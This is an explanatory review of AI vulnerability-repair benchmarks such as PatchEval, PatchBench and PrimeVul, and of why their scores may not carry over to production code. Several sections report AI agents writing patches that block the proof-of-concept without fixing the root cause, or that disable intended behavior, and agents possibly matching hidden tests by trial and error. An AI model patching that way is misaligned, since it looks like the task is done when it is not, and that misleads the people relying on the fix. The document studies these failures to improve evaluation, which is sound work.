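# Do scores on vulnerability-repair benchmarks carry over to large industrial codebases?

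## What repair benchmarks measure and what production code adds

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to break a security rule, for instance to read private data or run unauthorized code. Many publicly known vulnerabilities get an identifier in a shared catalog called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and each cataloged flaw is called a CVE. A patch is a change to the program's code that should remove the flaw. Writing one requires finding the faulty code, working out what is wrong with it, changing it, and checking that the change works and breaks nothing else. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 40,009 new CVEs in 2024, 38% more than the year before.

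AI systems can now write patches, and researchers score them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of mostly old, public flaws with automatic grading. Some scores are close to 100%. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex on SEC-bench, a set of 300 flaws in C and C++ programs, and Codex passed 97.3% of the tasks. A company considering such a system wants to know what share of the flaws in its own production code, the code it runs or ships to customers, the system would fix correctly. Transfer means how well a benchmark score predicts that share.

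### The crash and its cause

To show that a flaw is real, researchers write a proof of concept (PoC), an input or script that triggers it. For C and C++ programs, they usually run the PoC on a test version that contains a sanitizer, a tool that reports memory errors as they happen. The report includes the crash stack, the chain of function calls active when the program crashed. The root cause, the faulty code that makes the vulnerability possible, may be elsewhere.

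Shen and colleagues give an example from mruby, a small implementation of the programming language Ruby. Mruby compiles a Ruby program into simpler instructions, then runs them on a virtual machine. When a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler must pack them into an array. Because of a wrong constant, the compiler failed to do this for some calls, and the virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as the address of an array and read memory outside its bounds. The mruby developers fixed the root cause in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check in the virtual machine, where the crash occurred. This stopped the PoC from working, but the compiler still produced the same faulty instructions. As a result, a closely related operation still read out of bounds, and some inputs that had never caused a crash still gave silently wrong results.

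The developers' correction is an upstream fix, the patch that a project's own developers publish. It is also a semantically correct patch, meaning that it removes the vulnerability and keeps the program's intended behavior. The agent's patch neither fully removed the vulnerability nor fully kept the intended behavior.

### How a benchmark runs

A task usually starts from a copy of a real project as it stood before the upstream fix. An agent, a language model that uses tools in a loop, receives this copy and a written description of the bug. It may also get the PoC, or instructions for building and testing the program (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026, *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*). The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the task, the tools and the limits on time or money. The agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it ends its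 attempt or reaches a limit. The harness then rebuilds the program with the patch and runs the checks. A task counts as solved if the patch passes all of them, and the score is the share of tasks solved. Many benchmarks check only whether the original PoC still works, so their score is a PoC pass rate.

Benchmarks differ in how much of the job they leave to the agent. Wei and colleagues distinguish tasks that give the agent the faulty function from end-to-end tasks, in which the agent must also find it. If the harness lets the agent search the web or read the project's later version history, the agent may find the upstream fix. Such access to the solution during the test is called leakage. Contamination happens earlier, when the tasks or their solutions are included in the model's training data, so blocking web access doesn't prevent it.

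### The checks, from weakest to strongest

Researchers call a patch "plausible" when it passes the available checks. They use six kinds of checks, and how meaningful the label is depends on which ones the patch passed.

The weakest check is whether the patched program still compiles. The vulnerable program compiled too, so a patch that changed only a comment would pass.

Le and colleagues then run each PoC ten times, because some flaws, such as those that depend on timing, do not show up on every run. A PoC follows only one route to the flaw, so a patch that blocks it may leave others open. In *P2Patch*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They had one agent patch 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java projects and another attack each patched program. In 41% of runs, the attacker found a new working exploit for the same vulnerability after the patch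 had blocked the original. The attacker had a limited budget, so its failure in the other runs does not prove those patches complete.

Regression tests, the project's existing tests that old behavior still works, guard against patches that stop an attack by disabling a feature. But developers wrote them before anyone knew of the flaw, and the tests may never run the code around it. Le and colleagues give an example from PHP's range() function, which lists the values between two endpoints. The call range(9.9, []) crashed PHP because the code mistook a mixed pair of arguments for text. The PHP developers fixed the crash by correcting the type check. Another patch could stop it by raising an error whenever either argument is not text. Both patches block the PoC and pass PHP's existing tests, but the second also rejects range(9.9, '0'), a valid call that should return numbers.

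A developer's test, which the project's developers added with the upstream fix, distinguishes the two. In the PHP case, it runs exactly the call that the cruder patch breaks. Such a test covers only what the developers thought of, and some fixes come with no test at all; Le and colleagues left those cases out of their dataset. A developer's test can also be too strict. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that a test may depend on a name or message specific to the developers' own solution and so fail a different but equally good patch.

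Comparing outputs can test a patch on more than hand-picked cases. Shen and colleagues use fuzzing, the automatic generation of large numbers of inputs, and run the harmless inputs through two versions of the program, one with the agent's patch and one with a reference patch checked by hand. If the outputs differ, the agent's patch fails. Fuzzing cannot reach every path through a program, and when the team inspected patches from two agents that had passed every check, about 7% still left the root cause partly unfixed. Someone also has to interpret the differences, since the reference patch may have quirks of its own. Wu and colleagues cite an audit of general bug fixes in which reviewers examined 77 patches that such comparisons had flagged. The reviewers judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51.

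Human review ranks highest because a person can consider what the code is for. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, a 2026 paper, describes expert judgment as usually reliable but too laborious for organizations' current backlogs. Reviewers also disagree. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues summarize, 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five people reviewing each patch, and all five agreed on only 118. Reviewers can also be influenced by who they think wrote a patch. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between pairs of patches, all written by language models. They then falsely told the participants that a person had written one patch in each pair and an AI the other, and some participants switched to the patch labeled as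 human-written.

A project's own maintainers can also get a fix wrong. Iranmanesh and colleagues describe a vulnerability in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. An attacker could write files elsewhere on the machine by giving a file in an archive a name that led out of the target folder. In 2016 the project added a check that each file's full path begins with the path of the target folder. The check compared the paths as text, so it accepted a file bound for /tmp/x/target_EVIL as belonging to /tmp/x/target. This gap remained in the official fix for more than nine years. A benchmark that used the fix as its reference would have graded every other patch against a faulty standard. Shen and colleagues audited their reference patches one by one because of this risk.

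### What production code adds

Benchmark builders need projects that they can obtain, rebuild and test repeatedly, and large commercial systems often meet none of these requirements. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists million-line repositories, private dependencies, legacy build systems and in-house conventions among the features that small public benchmarks cannot fully represent. The survey offers this as a judgment, without measurements, but each feature could plausibly matter.

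Root causes are harder to find in a larger codebase. The agent can read only a small part of a system with millions of lines, and has to guess which part. The root cause can also be farther from the crash. In mruby both were in one modest project, while in a large product the bad value may come from a module that another team owns and pass through several interfaces before anything fails.

Slow builds reduce the number of attempts an agent can make, because it works by repeatedly editing, building and testing. Le and colleagues included only projects that build and test in under half an hour, which allows at least sixteen rounds in an eight-hour day, compared with two for a system that takes four hours. They also warn that an agent working on a slow project can run out of time before it has tested anything, and the harness then records a failure that has little to do with the model's ability.

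Models lose the advantage of familiarity when they work on private code. A popular open-source project probably appears many times in a model's training data, through its source code, its manual and people's questions about it, but a company's internal framework appears in no public training data, so the agent must learn its rules while doing the task. The instructions may also be less detailed than those in a benchmark. *RealSWE* (2026) replaced the task descriptions of a general coding benchmark with the sparse requests that users really write, and all seven models solved fewer tasks, with an average relative drop of 13.6% from their original scores.

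When a flaw is in a library that someone else maintains, the right fix may be to upgrade the library, and the new version may have changed functions that the product calls in hundreds of places. Le and colleagues tie each benchmark case to one version of one project, but a vendor may support several releases at once. Each older release needs a backport, which is the fix rewritten for code that has since diverged.

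Once a production program has enough users, some of them rely on undocumented behavior, such as the order of items in a list or the exact wording of an error message. A patch can fix the vulnerability, pass every test and still break a customer's system. A benchmark with a trusted reference patch might catch some of these failures by comparing outputs, but Shen and colleagues note that there is no reference patch in deployment.

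### Splitting the gap into three parts

Suppose an agent scores well on a benchmark and poorly inside a company. Some bookkeeping helps to say where the difference went. Take four rates for the same agent:

- S, the benchmark score: the share of tasks on which its patch passes the checks.
- B, the share of those same tasks on which its patch is semantically correct.
- U, the share it would fix correctly if the same tasks came in a form that no model had seen.
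- P, the share of production vulnerabilities it fixes correctly.

Then

**S − P = (S − B) + (B − U) + (U − P)**

The three differences on the right are called weak grading, contamination and difference in tasks. The equation holds for any four numbers because B and U cancel, so it is no evidence that any of the three differences is large, or even above zero.

In a hypothetical example, an agent passes the checks on 80 of 100 benchmark tasks. Careful review finds that 25 of the 80 passing patches are wrong and 5 of the 20 failing ones are right, so 60 are correct. The agent gets 50 right on disguised versions of the same tasks, and 30 right on 100 production vulnerabilities. Weak grading then accounts for 20 points of the 50-point gap between the benchmark and production scores, contamination for 10, and the difference in tasks for 20.

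The five good patches that failed matter because S − B is a net figure, and strict tests lower it. Both kinds of error occur in practice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a general coding benchmark, which found flawed tests in 59.4% of them. Some of these tests rejected valid patches, and others accepted wrong ones. The auditors had picked tasks on which models performed inconsistently, so the figure does not describe the benchmark as a whole.

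Others divide the problem similarly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats a public score as three coupled measurements: prior exposure to the tasks, the strength of the check, and how well the tasks represent the intended work. Cursor, which sells a coding agent and was introducing its own benchmark at the time, reports in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) that public scores are often only loosely related to real usefulness. It lists mismatched tasks, contamination and narrow grading among the reasons. Wu and colleagues give the best reason for keeping the parts separate, which is that they vary independently. For example, a new task can have weak tests, and a model may have memorized the answer to a task that has excellent ones. Better tests would bring S closer to B but would not reduce the rest of the gap.

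Contamination and difference in tasks are harder to separate than the equation suggests. Training on PHP's source code gives a model a general familiarity with the codebase, which still helps after someone rewrites the faulty function. This familiarity raises both U and B, so the middle term misses it. The benefit disappears only when the agent works on private code, and the equation then counts the loss as a difference in tasks.

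## Early datasets of isolated functions

The first large collections of real vulnerabilities for machine learning consisted of single functions extracted from their projects. Researchers used them to train and score models, first to detect vulnerable code and later to repair it. Benchmarks that give an agent a whole repository and run its patch have largely replaced them for measuring repair. The early datasets are still instructive because scores on them often fell sharply when researchers cleaned the data or ran the patches.

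### Mining fixes from public records

Big-Vul is one of the most widely used of these datasets. *A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes the scripts used to build it. The scripts collected entries from the CVE catalog, followed their links to public code repositories and found the commit (a recorded code change) that fixed each flaw. They labeled the old version of every function the commit changed as vulnerable, and functions it didn't change as non-vulnerable. The dataset has 11,823 functions labeled vulnerable and 253,096 labeled non-vulnerable. They came from 348 projects, but Chrome, Linux and Android supplied 70% of the vulnerable ones.

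Bhandari, Naseer and Moonen (2021) applied the same idea to 27 programming languages in *CVEfixes* and published their tool so that anyone could rerun it as new CVEs appeared. The first release covered 5,495 fix commits from 1,754 projects. They warned that a fix commit can leave part of the vulnerability in place or include unrelated changes.

Such extra changes were very common. For *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024), Risse, Liu and Böhme had two security researchers review 100 Big-Vul functions labeled vulnerable, and only 39 were. In 29 of the 61 wrong cases, the function had changed only as a consequence of the real fix. For example, if developers add a buffer-size parameter to one function, they must also edit every function that calls it, and the mining script then labels all the callers vulnerable. Another 19 functions had only unrelated edits, such as new comments, and in 13 cases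 the script had picked the wrong commit. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, cite an earlier audit that found 25% of labels correct in Big-Vul and 51.7% in CVEfixes. Both audits used small samples, so the exact rates are uncertain.

A second problem was overlap between training and test data. Researchers usually split these datasets at random into training and test sets. Ding and colleagues found that, ignoring differences in spacing, 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in Big-Vul's test set and 18.9% of those in CVEfixes' test set were exact copies of training examples. Near-copies add to the overlap, because developers often correct the same mistake in several functions in one commit, and a random split puts some of those functions in the training set and others in the test set.

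Even with better labels and splits, isolated functions would lack the context needed to judge whether they are vulnerable. Risse and colleagues give an example from TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, in which a function divides by a number that its caller supplies. The program crashes if that number is zero, but the function's code doesn't show whether any caller can pass zero. Reviewers confirmed 151 functions as vulnerable across Big-Vul and two similar datasets, and they needed information from outside the function in every case. Yet a simple classifier given only each function's word counts scored about as well as the best published detectors, so a high score was possible without any analysis of what the code does.

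### PrimeVul and the fall in detection scores

Ding and colleagues built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul, which tests whether a model can tell if a function is vulnerable. It does not test repair, so a low PrimeVul score is not direct evidence about patching, though the repair models discussed below were trained on the same kind of data.

The team merged Big-Vul, CVEfixes and two similar datasets and removed copies that differed only in spacing. They labeled a function vulnerable if it was the only one the fix commit changed, or if the CVE's official description pointed to it. Manual checks found 86% of labels correct under the first rule and 92% under the second. They then split the data by date, with the oldest 80% for training and the newest 10% for testing, and kept all functions from the same commit together.

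They reported results as F1, a score that is high only if a detector finds most of the vulnerable functions and raises few false alarms. StarCoder2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 of 68.26% when the team trained and tested it on Big-Vul. The same trained model scored 3.09% on PrimeVul. After retraining on PrimeVul's training set, it scored 18.05%. This is the fairer figure to compare with 68.26%, because in both cases the training and test data came from the same source.

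Cleaning the data explains only part of the drop in F1. Vulnerable functions make up about 2.7% of PrimeVul's test set and 4.5% of Big-Vul, and F1 drops when they are rarer, even if the detector is equally good. Splitting by date also means that the model is tested on newer code than it was trained on. StarCoder2's accuracy stayed between 96% and 97% throughout, because so few functions are vulnerable that a model that calls every function safe is nearly always right.

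PrimeVul also includes pairs of a vulnerable function and its fixed version, and a model gets credit only if it flags the first and clears the second. GPT-4 did this for 13% of pairs, while tossing a coin for each function would get 25%. Much newer models do little better when they see only the function. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested seven, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, and they got between 7% and 18% of PrimeVul pairs right. Coin tosses would also get 25% of pairs backwards, which the stronger models rarely do. On a larger set of pairs, Opus 4.8 was right on 18% and backwards on 2%. For most of the rest, it gave both versions the same answer.

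The function's text does contain some usable information. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of smaller open models, and it ranked the vulnerable version above the fixed one in 78% of pairs of similar length. However, the signal came from code that patches add, so the classifier may have learned to recognize patches more than flaws.

### Repair scores, with and without tests

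Researchers also used these datasets to train models to write patches, and usually counted a patch as correct only if it matched the developers' fix character for character. In *Rethinking the Capability of Fine-Tuned Language Models for Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Han, Kwak and colleagues (2026) re-examined three such models, VulRepair, VulMaster and VulAdvisor. All three are versions of CodeT5, a 2021 language model for code, trained further on vulnerability fixes. The models reproduced over 70% of the fixes in their training data but only 18% to 23% of those in their test sets.

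The models' test scores also depended partly on parameter names. When Han and colleagues replaced a function's parameter names with random ones, which doesn't change what the code does, exact matches fell from 18.3% to 12.0% for VulRepair, from 20.5% to 12.5% for VulMaster and from 23.3% to 15.2% for VulAdvisor.

The models had also been trained on many of the answers. VulMaster's developers removed duplicates from the merged Big-Vul and CVEfixes data but left functions from the same commit on both sides of the split. Of VulMaster's 330 exact matches, 291 had another function from the same commit in the training set, as did 253 of VulRepair's 295. When Han and colleagues retrained both models on older fixes and tested them on newer ones, exact matches fell from 18.3% to 4.96% for VulRepair and from 20.47% to 5.15% for VulMaster. Newer vulnerabilities may also be harder, but given how many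 matches had this overlap, contamination probably caused most of the fall.

Exact matching also rejects correct patches that differ from the developers' fix. In one case, the developers limited an array's size with a named constant from another file. The model had no access to that file and used 128 instead. Exact matching counts this reasonable choice as a failure. So Han and colleagues built L-AVRBench, a set of 70 C and C++ vulnerabilities, each with a PoC and the project's tests. They chose only flaws that the developers had fixed within one function, and generated 36 patches per flaw with each model.

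Of the 7,560 patches, 131 blocked the PoC and passed the project's tests, and only 4 of those matched the text of the developers' fixes. Looser measures of textual similarity did little to distinguish passing patches from failing ones, since their scores largely overlapped. VulMaster produced at least one passing patch for 15 of the 70 vulnerabilities, VulAdvisor for 5 and VulRepair for 4.

Running tests accepted valid patches that text matching had rejected, but it also accepted bad ones. The team reviewed all 131 by hand and judged each model's best patch for every vulnerability it had passed. That patch was acceptable in 4 of VulMaster's 15 cases, 2 of VulRepair's 4 and none of VulAdvisor's 5, although VulAdvisor had the highest exact-match score of the three on its own dataset. Most of the patches the reviewers rejected stopped the attack by changing what the function was supposed to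 do. In the equation above, VulMaster's benchmark score S was 21% and its rate of semantically correct patches B was about 6%, so weak grading alone accounted for about 16 points.

### A general model on Vul4J

Vul4J, a benchmark from 2022, contains 79 Java vulnerabilities, each with a runnable PoC written as a unit test. Al-Maamari (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail*, reproduced 64 of them and asked a general-purpose model for five patches each. The model is Gemini 3.0 Flash in the paper's setup section but Gemini 2.0 Flash in its introduction. The prompt contained the vulnerable code and the type of flaw, and the model could not run anything or retry after a failure. One run failed for technical reasons, which left 319 patches.

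| Result | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the PoC and passed all tests | 79 | 24.8% |
| Failed on both security and function | 164 | 51.4% |
| Did not compile | 42 | 13.2% |
| Passed the functional tests but left the flaw open | 33 | 10.3% |
| Blocked the PoC but broke a test | 1 | 0.3% |

The 51.4% figure probably makes the patches look worse than they were. The median patch passed 99.9% of the project's tests, so many patches counted as breaking a program failed only a few tests. Those few may have included the PoCs, which are ordinary unit tests. If the full suite included them, a patch that left the flaw open would automatically count as a functional failure too. Either way, three quarters of the patches were inadequate.

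The type of flaw mattered more than the complexity of the code. The model fixed 45% of infinite loops but no cases of improper input validation, a broad category where the right fix depends on what the application should accept. Neither the length of the code nor the number of paths through it predicted success, though the model did worse where the human fix was larger. That may not hold for production systems, since the model never had to search a large codebase.

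Al-Maamari found almost no patches that fell just short of full marks and concluded that refining a failed patch would rarely help. But half of the marks depended on the PoC, which a patch either blocks or doesn't, so the scoring itself made such scores unlikely. The experiment did not test what an agent could do with the error messages.

### Real and artificial vulnerabilities

Artificial flaws that behave like real ones would give researchers an unlimited supply of tasks that no model had seen. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and Degiovanni, 2025) compared the two kinds using 15 real vulnerabilities from Vul4J and 41 artificial versions of them. An earlier project had made the artificial versions by having a language model alter the fixed code, keeping only alterations that made the same tests fail with the same error messages as the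 real vulnerability.

In one real case, an attacker could use ".." in a web address to reach restricted folders. The developers' fix checks the finished address for such sequences. The artificial version still contains the check but applies it to the parameter's name instead of the address, so it catches nothing.

Garg and Degiovanni tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and a version of DeepSeek R1. Each model saw only the vulnerable function and had one attempt to patch it. A patch counted as successful if it compiled and blocked the proof-of-concept exploit, and other behavior was not checked. Eight of the 15 real vulnerabilities (53%) were successfully patched by at least one model, compared with only 10 of the 41 artificial ones (24%), and every model had a higher success rate on the real ones.

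Memorization could explain this gap, because the real flaws and their fixes had been public for years. For one flaw in an encryption library, all 14 models produced the same two-line change as the official patch. But the artificial flaws may also be harder. A check that looks right but tests the wrong variable is easier to overlook than the missing check in the original flaw. In addition, 17 of the 41 artificial flaws are variants of just two vulnerabilities, and no model fixed any of the 17. Without them, the success rate on artificial flaws is 10 of 24, or 42%, which narrows the gap considerably.

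The study gives little support for using artificial flaws to predict success on real ones. The two models that fixed the most artificial flaws (8 and 7) were also among the best on real ones (6 and 7, respectively). The other twelve models each fixed 1 to 4 artificial flaws and 3 to 6 real ones, ranges too narrow to show whether the two rankings agree.

### Why the field moved to whole repositories

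Function datasets remain useful for comparing models with little effort on flaws that can be fixed locally. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Real World Vulnerability Repair in C/C++ Code* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested LLMs on 223 code snippets and found that models such as GPT-4 could repair simple memory leaks but did worse when a fix required reasoning about other parts of the program. Researchers can also use the datasets to find real fixes. For *AEGIS* (2026), a vulnerability detection system, researchers took pairs from PrimeVul and used the recorded commits to download each project as it stood at the time, which gave the system the callers that the original dataset lacked.

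Repairs often depend on that surrounding code. Han and colleagues found that about 70% of the fixes in the merged Big-Vul and CVEfixes data use variables or functions defined outside the function under repair. Some fixes also require changes outside that function. One of Garg and Degiovanni's real cases was a flaw in Apache Batik, a Java graphics library, that let a malicious image file read private files. A complete fix needed a safer setting in the code and a newer version of Batik in the build file. Most models changed the setting, but none made both changes, and their input did not include the build file.

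A function-level task also gives the model the faulty function. An agent working in a whole repository has to find that function itself, but it can read the callers, edit the build file and test its patch before submitting it. Contamination remains a risk in repository-level tasks, and PatchBench addresses it by moving old vulnerabilities into unfamiliar code.

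## PatchEval: scores before and after the tests were corrected

The PatchEval benchmark tests patches by running them inside whole projects. Wei and colleagues, from ByteDance and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, released it in November 2025, when the best score was 23%. In July 2026 the project released a version with revised tests, and the best score in its new table is 84%. Some of the original tests had rejected valid fixes, so the old scores understated what the models could do. It is hard to say by how much, because the models and agents also changed.

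### Building the tasks

Wei and colleagues collected 1,000 CVEs from 2015 to 2025 in open-source projects written in Go, JavaScript and Python. These languages are popular and have many CVEs, but earlier benchmarks that ran patches had concentrated on C, C++ and Java. Flaws in C programs are mostly memory errors, while these projects have more problems such as faulty login checks and code that runs an attacker's commands. Fix commits often include unrelated edits, which had made many labels in Big-Vul wrong, so four security researchers cut each fix down to the lines that remove the flaw. Eight senior experts then reviewed the 1,000 trimmed patches and revised 103 of them.

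The team needed a PoC for each flaw to test patches by running them. They first looked for tests that developers had added with the fix, and accepted a test as a PoC if it failed on the vulnerable version and passed on the fixed one. They found public PoCs for 442 CVEs and got 192 of them working, spending at most two hours on each. They tried to write PoCs for the other 558 under the same limit and succeeded for 38. This gave 230 runnable tasks, each in a container, which is an isolated environment with the project and its dependencies installed. The time limit probably favored projects that are easy to build, and large industrial systems often aren't.

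In PatchEval, a patch has to pass the proof-of-concept exploit test and any existing unit tests the benchmark's team found for the affected code. *ExploreRepair* (2026), which tests a repair system on PatchEval, reports that only 176 of the 230 tasks have both kinds of test. In the other 54, a patch could probably break other behavior and still pass. The researchers also dropped seven of the 176 because the benchmark's test files did not compile with the vulnerable code.

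### The original scores

Wei and colleagues tested ten models, each with a single prompt, and three agents. In the easier setting, the prompt included the faulty function, a description of the flaw and an earlier fix for a similar one. Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed 52 of the 230 flaws, and the best agent, SWE-agent running the same model, fixed 53. When the agents had to find the faulty function themselves, SWE-agent fixed only 32, and another agent, OpenHands, fixed the most, at 43.

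Nearly all the failures came from the PoC tests. When SWE-agent was given the vulnerability's location, it failed 177 tasks, and in 169 of them its patch did not pass the PoC test.

Success also fell sharply as the reference fix got larger. These are averages over all 13 models and agents, with the location given:

| Size of reference fix | Tasks | Average share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 lines | 59 | 32.5% |
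| 5–10 lines | 44 | 23.6% |
| 10–20 lines | 62 | 13.4% |
| 20–50 lines | 46 | 10.0% |
| Over 50 lines | 19 | 2.1% |
| One file | 202 | 20.5% |
| Two files | 21 | 6.2% |
| Three or more files | 7 | 0% |

Larger fixes are harder to write, but they also have more valid versions, so a good patch is more likely to fail a test written for one particular version. Part of the decline may therefore come from the tests. PatchEval also provides little evidence about fixes that cross several parts of a system, because only seven of its tasks span three or more files.

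### The revised tests

The new version, *PatchEval-Verified* (2026), keeps the 230 CVEs. According to its release notes, some of the original PoCs came from the projects' own regression tests and depended too closely on how the developers had written their fix. The team's acceptance rule could not detect this, because a test that only the developers' exact solution can pass also fails before their fix and passes after it.

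A flaw described in *Learning from Repair Experience* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a test could go wrong. A JavaScript package read PDF files by adding the file's name to a shell command, so an attacker could hide a second command in the name. In the correct patch, a helper function returns the program's name and its arguments separately, and the package runs them without a shell. A test that checks what the helper returns would reject a patch that leaves the helper unchanged and makes the call safe elsewhere, even though that patch also stops the attack.

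The revision also made some tests stricter. Each container includes a patch based on the original fix, and the project warns that this patch may fail the strengthened PoC. This could be because some official fixes are incomplete, like the one in plexus-utils, or because some new tests require more than the CVE describes. The project does not report how many tests it loosened or tightened.

Keeping that patch in the container also means the answer could leak to the agent. The project leaves the official fix out of the agent's prompt, but its main instructions don't mention removing the patch file before the agent starts or blocking web access. There is no evidence that any agent used the file.

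Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest score in the new table, with 193 of 230 vulnerabilities fixed (83.9%). Codex with GPT-5.5 fixed 187, and OpenCode with Qwen3.7 Plus had the lowest score, with 144 (62.6%). Each agent had one attempt and was not given the faulty function, so the comparable 2025 result is OpenHands's 43 (18.7%), about 65 points below the new top score.

### Why the score rose

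The new table includes none of the systems from 2025, so it can't isolate the effect of the test revision. Hu and colleagues published their results in May 2026, two months before the revision, so they presumably used the original tests. Their results give some idea of how much models and agents had improved by then.

| System | Location given | Tests | Fixed, of 230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, single prompt | Yes | Original | 52 |
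| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | Original | 53 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | Original | 43 |
| GPT-5-mini, single prompt | Yes | Presumably original | 34 |
| Simple agent, GPT-5-mini | Yes | Presumably original | 78 |
| Simple agent, Devstral-123B | Yes | Presumably original | 119 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | No | Revised | 193 |

Working as an agent raised GPT-5-mini's score from 34 to 78, whereas adding examples to the single prompt raised it only to 39. But agents hardly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, with two of the three scoring lower than the single prompt. The benefit of an agent evidently depends on the model, so a fixed share of the rise can't be attributed to agents.

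Better models also made a large difference. In the same simple agent, DeepSeek-V3.1 fixed 53 flaws on its first attempt, Qwen3.5-Plus fixed 100 and Devstral-123B fixed 119. OpenHands fixed 49 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 84 with GPT-5, though the second figure comes from a different paper, which may have used different settings.

The best first-attempt score with the vulnerability's location given rose from 53 to 119, apparently without any change in the tests. The further rise to 193 combines the effects of newer models, a different agent and the revised tests, which can't be separated using the published scores. Codex also had to find the faulty function itself, which is harder, so the combined effect of these changes may be larger than the difference of 74.

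Contamination also complicates the comparison, because the CVEs and their fixes are public and Wei and colleagues could not rule out that models had trained on them. Newer models may have trained on more of them. A model that has memorized the official fix will pass a test that accepts only that fix, so the original tests may have favored memorization over equally good new solutions.

Some higher scores on the original tests came from repeated attempts. Hu and colleagues let the simple agent retry its unsolved tasks up to 15 times, which raised GPT-5-mini's score from 78 to 194. With notes from earlier attempts, Qwen3.5-Plus reached 220, so at most ten of the original tests were impossible to pass. But many others could still have rejected a valid first attempt, and the agent may have found the form they required through trial and error. When Wei and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro its test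 results and let it revise its patches, its score also rose, from 52 to 134 after ten rounds. A company fixing a new flaw usually has no hidden test to show which patches need another attempt.

In the newest results, the number of flaws a model fixed varied with the harness. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EviRepair*, ran the same models in several harnesses with network access disabled. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fixed 180 flaws in Codex and 202 in OpenCode, while GLM-5.2 fixed 155 in Codex and 140 in OpenCode. Their own system, which uses separate agents to diagnose the flaw, write the patch and review the evidence, fixed 205 (89.1%) with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Shi and colleagues do not say which version of the tests they used. PatchEval's own table lists 154 fixes for GLM-5.2 in OpenCode, 14 more than in their experiment. The difference could come from the tests, the settings or chance.

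For larger fixes, of 21 to 50 lines, Shi and colleagues report average success rates of about 72% for their system and 56% for Codex and OpenCode, compared with 10% for similar fixes in 2025. Their system still fixed none of the tasks that required changes to four or more files.

Rerunning the 2025 patches through the revised tests could isolate the effect of the tests by showing how many patches change from fail to pass, or from pass to fail. Anyone could do this with little work if the experiment logs published by Wei and colleagues include those patches, because the new evaluator accepts patches from any system.

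### Correcting five tests out of twenty

Gatti Pinheiro (2026) has already made this kind of comparison with a smaller benchmark, in *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*. He tested five models on 20 recent CVEs from 18 Python projects. His benchmark, CVE-Bench, shares its name with earlier, unrelated ones. Each model tried every CVE three times, once with the full security advisory, once with only a report of what an attacker could do, and once with the file and function but only a hint of the problem.

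Many of the official fixes came without tests, so Gatti Pinheiro had the model Claude Sonnet write tests from the advisory, the vulnerable code and the fix. He checked that each test failed before the fix and passed after it. PatchEval had used the same check and still included some overly strict tests. In May 2026 he found that five of his 20 tests rejected valid fixes. After he corrected them and recalculated the results, every model's score rose by 3 to 7 points and the ranking stayed the same.

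With 60 runs per model, this is a gain of two to four runs. The five tests had graded 15 of each model's runs, so most of those results did not change. The effect on PatchEval could be larger or smaller, depending on how many of its tests were too strict and how often models wrote valid alternatives.

Even with the corrected tests, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 30 of its 60 runs, and in 12 of 20 (60%) when it had the full advisory. It scored 81% on PatchEval-Verified. With 20 tasks, a score of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 80%, so chance could explain much of the gap. Contamination may also explain some of it, since 16 of the 20 CVEs became public after March 2026 and models are less likely to have seen their fixes.

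The harness probably lowered the score too. It stopped each run after 20 turns and gave the agent no general command line. GPT-5.5 edited no code in at least 16 of its 60 runs. In one of those runs, a two-line check would have fixed a login flaw. GPT-5.5 opened the right file on its third turn, then read other files until it ran out of turns.

Tests still have to be strict enough to catch incomplete fixes. In JupyterHub, a server for shared programming notebooks, GPT-5.4-mini found a check with too many exceptions but removed the wrong exception. Its patch passed every regression test, and only the hidden security test showed that the attack still worked.

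### Grading by the exploit alone

Running the original attack against the patched program makes the result depend much less on how the developers wrote their fix. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for 23 Python CVEs from 2017 to 2024. Each exploit had to succeed on the vulnerable version and fail on the patched one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 12 models tested, repairing 5 of 23 (21.7%).

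This is close to its score on the original PatchEval, but the tasks differed. Wang and colleagues gave the models the vulnerable files without describing the flaw, and the models had to find it and write a patch in a strict format. The six models they analyzed in detail missed the vulnerable code in 57% to 78% of cases. DeepSeek V3 found no vulnerability to fix in 20 of the 23. The low scores therefore mostly reflect difficulty in finding flaws, and they don't show whether PatchEval's original tests were fair.

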